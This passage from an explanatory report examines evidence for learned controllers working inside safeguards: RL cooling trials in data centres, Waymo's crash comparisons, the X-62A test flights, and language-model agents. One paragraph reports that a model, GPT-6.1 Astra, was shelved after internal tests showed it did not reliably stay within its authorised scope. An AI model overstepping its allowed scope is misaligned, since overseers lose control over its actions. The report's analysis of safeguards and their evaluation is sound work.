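4. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, again penalising disagreement. Occasionally it favoured disagreement instead, to learn more.
5. The building's own control system checked the choice and could change it.

Suppose the networks predict a water temperature of 7.2°C on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2°C. With α = 2, the agent treats the temperature as 7.6°C and rejects the action if the limit is 7.5°C. The agent therefore combines constraints with a margin for uncertainty in its predictions, and a separate check also screens its actions.

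Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the agent and the existing rules for three months at each site. They left out the first two hours after each switch and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The agent used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. It kept to the limits about as often as the existing rules did, though both sometimes broke them. Engineers had tuned the rules beforehand, so the agent might save more at an average plant. At one site the savings grew during the test, possibly because the agent had more data, because engineers fixed the software, or because autumn weather left more room for improvement.

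A longer trial took place in a commercial data centre in China. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ran a learned controller there for over 2,000 hours. It set the fan speeds and water valves of the air-cooling units in two server rooms. The controller learned from operating records alone, and part of its caution came from the reward. For each temperature sensor in the cold aisles, it lost points in proportion to

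ln(1 + exp(temperature − limit))

This penalty is about 0.05 three degrees below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 3.05 three degrees above it. The agent therefore had an incentive to slow the warming before the temperature reached the limit. Another training term kept the agent's actions close to the recorded ones.

In one early test, the air-cooling units used 3.62% as much energy as the servers, compared with 4.42% under the standard controllers, a reduction of 18%. Across all the tests, the reduction was between 14% and 21%. Zhan and colleagues observed no temperature violations, but even if every hour were an independent trial, the 3/n rule would still allow violations in up to 0.15% of hours, or about 13 hours a year. The measured saving also leaves out the chillers' energy, and the controller may shift some work to the chillers because it slowed the fans and opened the water valves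 slightly further.

Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes an agent with a much smaller job. Since 2021, it has set the supply airflow target in one data-centre region, while the limits on temperature and humidity have stayed fixed. The agent trained in a physics simulator that could include weather missing from the historical records. Meta reports that the data centre stayed within its temperature specification and that the company was extending the method to its other existing data centres.

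| Study | What the agent controlled | Compared with | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble and Gao | Cooling in several data centres | Past performance | About 30% of energy per unit of cooling |
| Luo and colleagues | Chiller plants at two sites | Tuned rules on alternate days | 9% and 13% of chiller-plant energy |
| Zhan and colleagues | Air-cooling units in two rooms | Standard controllers on other dates | 14–21% of air-cooling energy, relative to server energy |
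| Meta | Airflow in one region | Earlier operation | 20% of fan energy, 4% of water |

These percentages have different denominators and baselines, so the controller with the largest one is not necessarily the best. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) notes that such figures are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator would save. The smallest energy savings in the table come from the trial with the most careful comparison.

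*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system for hotels, an agent designed to set cooling valves. Fixed rules limit each change to ten percentage points and make the valve hold its position between changes. Since 19 September 2026 the agent has run on 104 units in shadow mode, where it records its recommendations but nobody carries them out. Shadow mode can reveal strange recommendations, but it can't show whether guests would have been comfortable or how much energy the hotel would have saved. Ali and colleagues state that they have not yet established either comfort or energy savings.

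Their development work also showed that a safeguard can complicate learning. The training algorithm normally adjusts the randomness of the agent's actions towards a target. The limit on valve changes made that target unreachable, but the algorithm kept adjusting towards it, so the team replaced the automatic adjustment with a fixed schedule.

### Which component earned the savings

Luo and colleagues reported no ablations because they found them infeasible during the trials. Each version would have had to run through a range of weather while the plant kept changing. Chillers lose efficiency as deposits build up and regain it after cleaning, and temperature sensors drift until someone recalibrates them. A change in energy use could come from any of these.

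Such tests would take a long time. Ali and colleagues calculated that their planned hotel trial would need about four weeks to measure a saving of 10% to within half its size, at 68% confidence. A saving of 5% would take about four months, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the time. By the same scaling, measuring the effect of an ingredient that saves 2.5% would take well over a year. Testing every combination of Google's eight safeguards would require 256 versions of the system, and no operator would allow most of them.

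Zhan and colleagues ran their ablations on a small testbed with 22 servers and one cooling unit, where overheating would do less damage. When they removed a requirement that the learned model respect a symmetry of physics, energy efficiency fell in six-hour runs. They also tested other learning methods, two of which saved energy but performed poorly on temperature safety. The testbed let them test parts of the method separately, which they could not do in the data centre. But with only one cooling unit, they could not test coordination between units, and in the data centre the savings tended to grow as the agent controlled more units.

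Other tests suggest that results depend on how a designer handles safety. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) cites a study in which an agent first imitated the existing control system and a separate step then corrected its unsafe actions. This approach led to far fewer temperature violations than reward shaping and still saved substantial power. The same paper finds that algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployment.

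Field trials also often leave out the strongest competitor. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes an agent that Silvestri and colleagues tested in a real building over a two-month cooling season. It controlled the temperature 68% better than the best rule-based controller without using more energy. In simulation, however, the agent had used 29% more energy than an ideal predictive controller that controlled the temperature equally well. An ideal controller may be unattainable in practice, but the result shows that a learned agent that beats the existing rules is not necessarily the best available option.

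### Driverless cars

Two developers have described designs that pair a learned planner with a separate check. In 2025, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, described a large learned model that proposes a path for the car and a separate layer that checks it. In January 2026, Nvidia described two parallel systems for a Mercedes-Benz car, one learned end to end and one built with conventional methods as a safeguard. A human driver still has to supervise that car, so its crash record would reflect the driver and the software together.

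Waymo has by far the more informative record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had with an estimate for average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The rates in the table are crashes per million miles.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human estimate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
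| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Waymo's researchers estimate the human crash rate from police crash records and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates. They exclude freeways and give more weight to the parts of each city where the taxis drive most. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes so that the human rate is comparable with the taxis' rate. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A taxi that hits someone else's car after 100 miles also has a rate of one crashed vehicle per 100 miles, but it would wrongly look twice as dangerous if compared with the human rate of one crash per 200 miles.

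Many minor injuries are never reported to the police, so the researchers also raise the human injury rate, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles. Waymo's advantage would be smaller, but its rate would still be 74% lower.

The percentages also depend on the human crash rate in each city. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury crashes than the human estimate in San Francisco and 65% fewer in Los Angeles. Waymo's own rates were fairly similar, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles, so most of the difference comes from the estimated human rates, which were 6.71 and 2.49.

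The reduction in serious-injury crashes is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with an estimated 58 or so for human drivers. A fleet that would be expected to have nearly nine such crashes could have had only three by chance, so the true reduction could be only about 85%, which is still large. Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths because its fleet has not driven enough miles for a reliable one.

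Researchers outside the company have partly checked the results. A study by Waymo employees and others, covering 56.7 million miles, passed peer review at *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. In its summary of that study, Waymo reports 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, did its own analysis, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Its researchers examined 736 crashes on public roads and judged 22% serious enough for a police report. Of those more serious crashes, 64 involved Waymo's driverless cars, over about 50 million miles.

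IIHS could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because no other developer's mileage was available. Without mileage, the crash records can't be used to compare one company's design with another's. Even if every company's crash rate were known, the comparison would be between whole companies, which also differ in their sensors, cities and maintenance.

Waymo's own figures do not separate the planner's effect from that of its check either. They pool several generations of software and hardware and omit how often the check rejected a path. People at a remote centre can also give a car extra information in unusual situations. The record is strong evidence that this combination has fewer injury crashes than average human drivers on the roads it serves. It does not show how many crashes the learned planner would have had alone, or whether a simpler planner with the same check would have done as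 well.

### A test aircraft and general language-model agents

The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force uses for research. Between December 2022 and September 2023, learned agents flew it on 21 test flights in a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The flights included mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. Safety pilots on board the X-62A could switch the agent off, and the aircraft could automatically disconnect experimental software if the plane went outside set flight limits. DARPA reported in 2024 that the safety pilots did not have to take over during the dogfights.

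The 21 flights are good evidence that a learned agent can fly a fast jet close to another aircraft, but weak evidence about rare failures. Even if none of them had needed a takeover, the true takeover rate could be as high as 13% per flight at 95% confidence. Engineers also changed over 100,000 lines of software during the programme, so the flights did not all test the same system.

Language-model agents raise the opposite problem, because companies can quickly record many uses, but those uses have little in common. In September 2026, Anthropic offered one underlying model with two sets of safeguards, as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Comparing the two is closer to an ablation than anything in driving or cooling, because only the safeguards differ. Incident counts from ordinary use would still be misleading if the two versions had different customers. A fair test would give both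 versions the same requests and measure harmful actions and completed tasks.

Later that month, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. The decision prevented failures in public use but also means there will be no field record from that release.

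The scope of a general agent is much harder to define than that of a cooling system, and Luo and colleagues found even a chiller plant difficult. Facility managers could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they could not list every limit in advance. Some of the limits they did list conflicted, and at times the agent had no permitted action. The team had to work with the engineers on site to find the conflicts and relax the limits. A language-model agent may receive a new task with every request, so its developers cannot refine one fixed list like this.

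### How much safety depends on narrow conditions

In all of the cooling, driving and flight systems, the learned part works inside limits that it cannot change by itself.

| System | Learned part | Safeguard | When the two disagree | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's cooling | Predictions of energy use and temperature | Operators' limits and a local check | The older rules or a person can take over | A narrowed range of settings |
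| Commercial chillers | Predictions for each combination of settings | Limits, and a rule for the number of chillers | The agent or the building system blocks or changes the action | One set of limits per plant |
| Waymo's taxis | Planned path | A separate validation layer | The path must pass validation | Selected cities, mostly surface streets |
| X-62A | Flight commands | Flight limits and safety pilots | The software disconnects or a pilot takes over | Supervised test flights |

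Some operators gave up generality or performance for safety. Gamble and Gao write that they deliberately kept Google's system within a narrow operating range, which meant giving up some energy savings. Luo and colleagues did not let the agent control the order in which chillers start, because the effects last for weeks and the agent could not predict that far ahead. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in places with little snow, so it does not show how the cars would perform on an icy motorway.

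The same pattern appears in robots that work with people. *A survey on deep reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction* (2026) finds that the methods closest to industrial use adjust only a few properties of the robot's response, such as its stiffness. Products already use filters based on barrier functions, but not learned policies with a certified bound on their errors. The survey also finds that the systems most ready for deployment combine several approaches, which supports the use of hybrids.

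However, it warns that the parts of a hybrid can fail together. Suppose a policy acts dangerously in 1% of situations, and its filter misses danger in 1% of situations. If these failures are independent, a dangerous action gets through in 0.01% of situations. If both parts learned from the same people and those people change their behaviour, the failures may coincide, and the rate could reach 1%. Unexpected changes like this are less likely in a narrow set of conditions, which may be one reason the hybrids in these field tests work well.

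An operator may start an agent under narrow conditions only because nobody has tested it yet, so those conditions alone do not prove that its safety depends on them. In the Chinese data centre, the operator first let the agent control 4 of the 11 cooling units in a room, then 6, then all of them. Savings tended to grow as the agent controlled more units, and Zhan and colleagues still observed no temperature violations. The operator could therefore lift the early restriction in those two rooms without a visible loss of safety.
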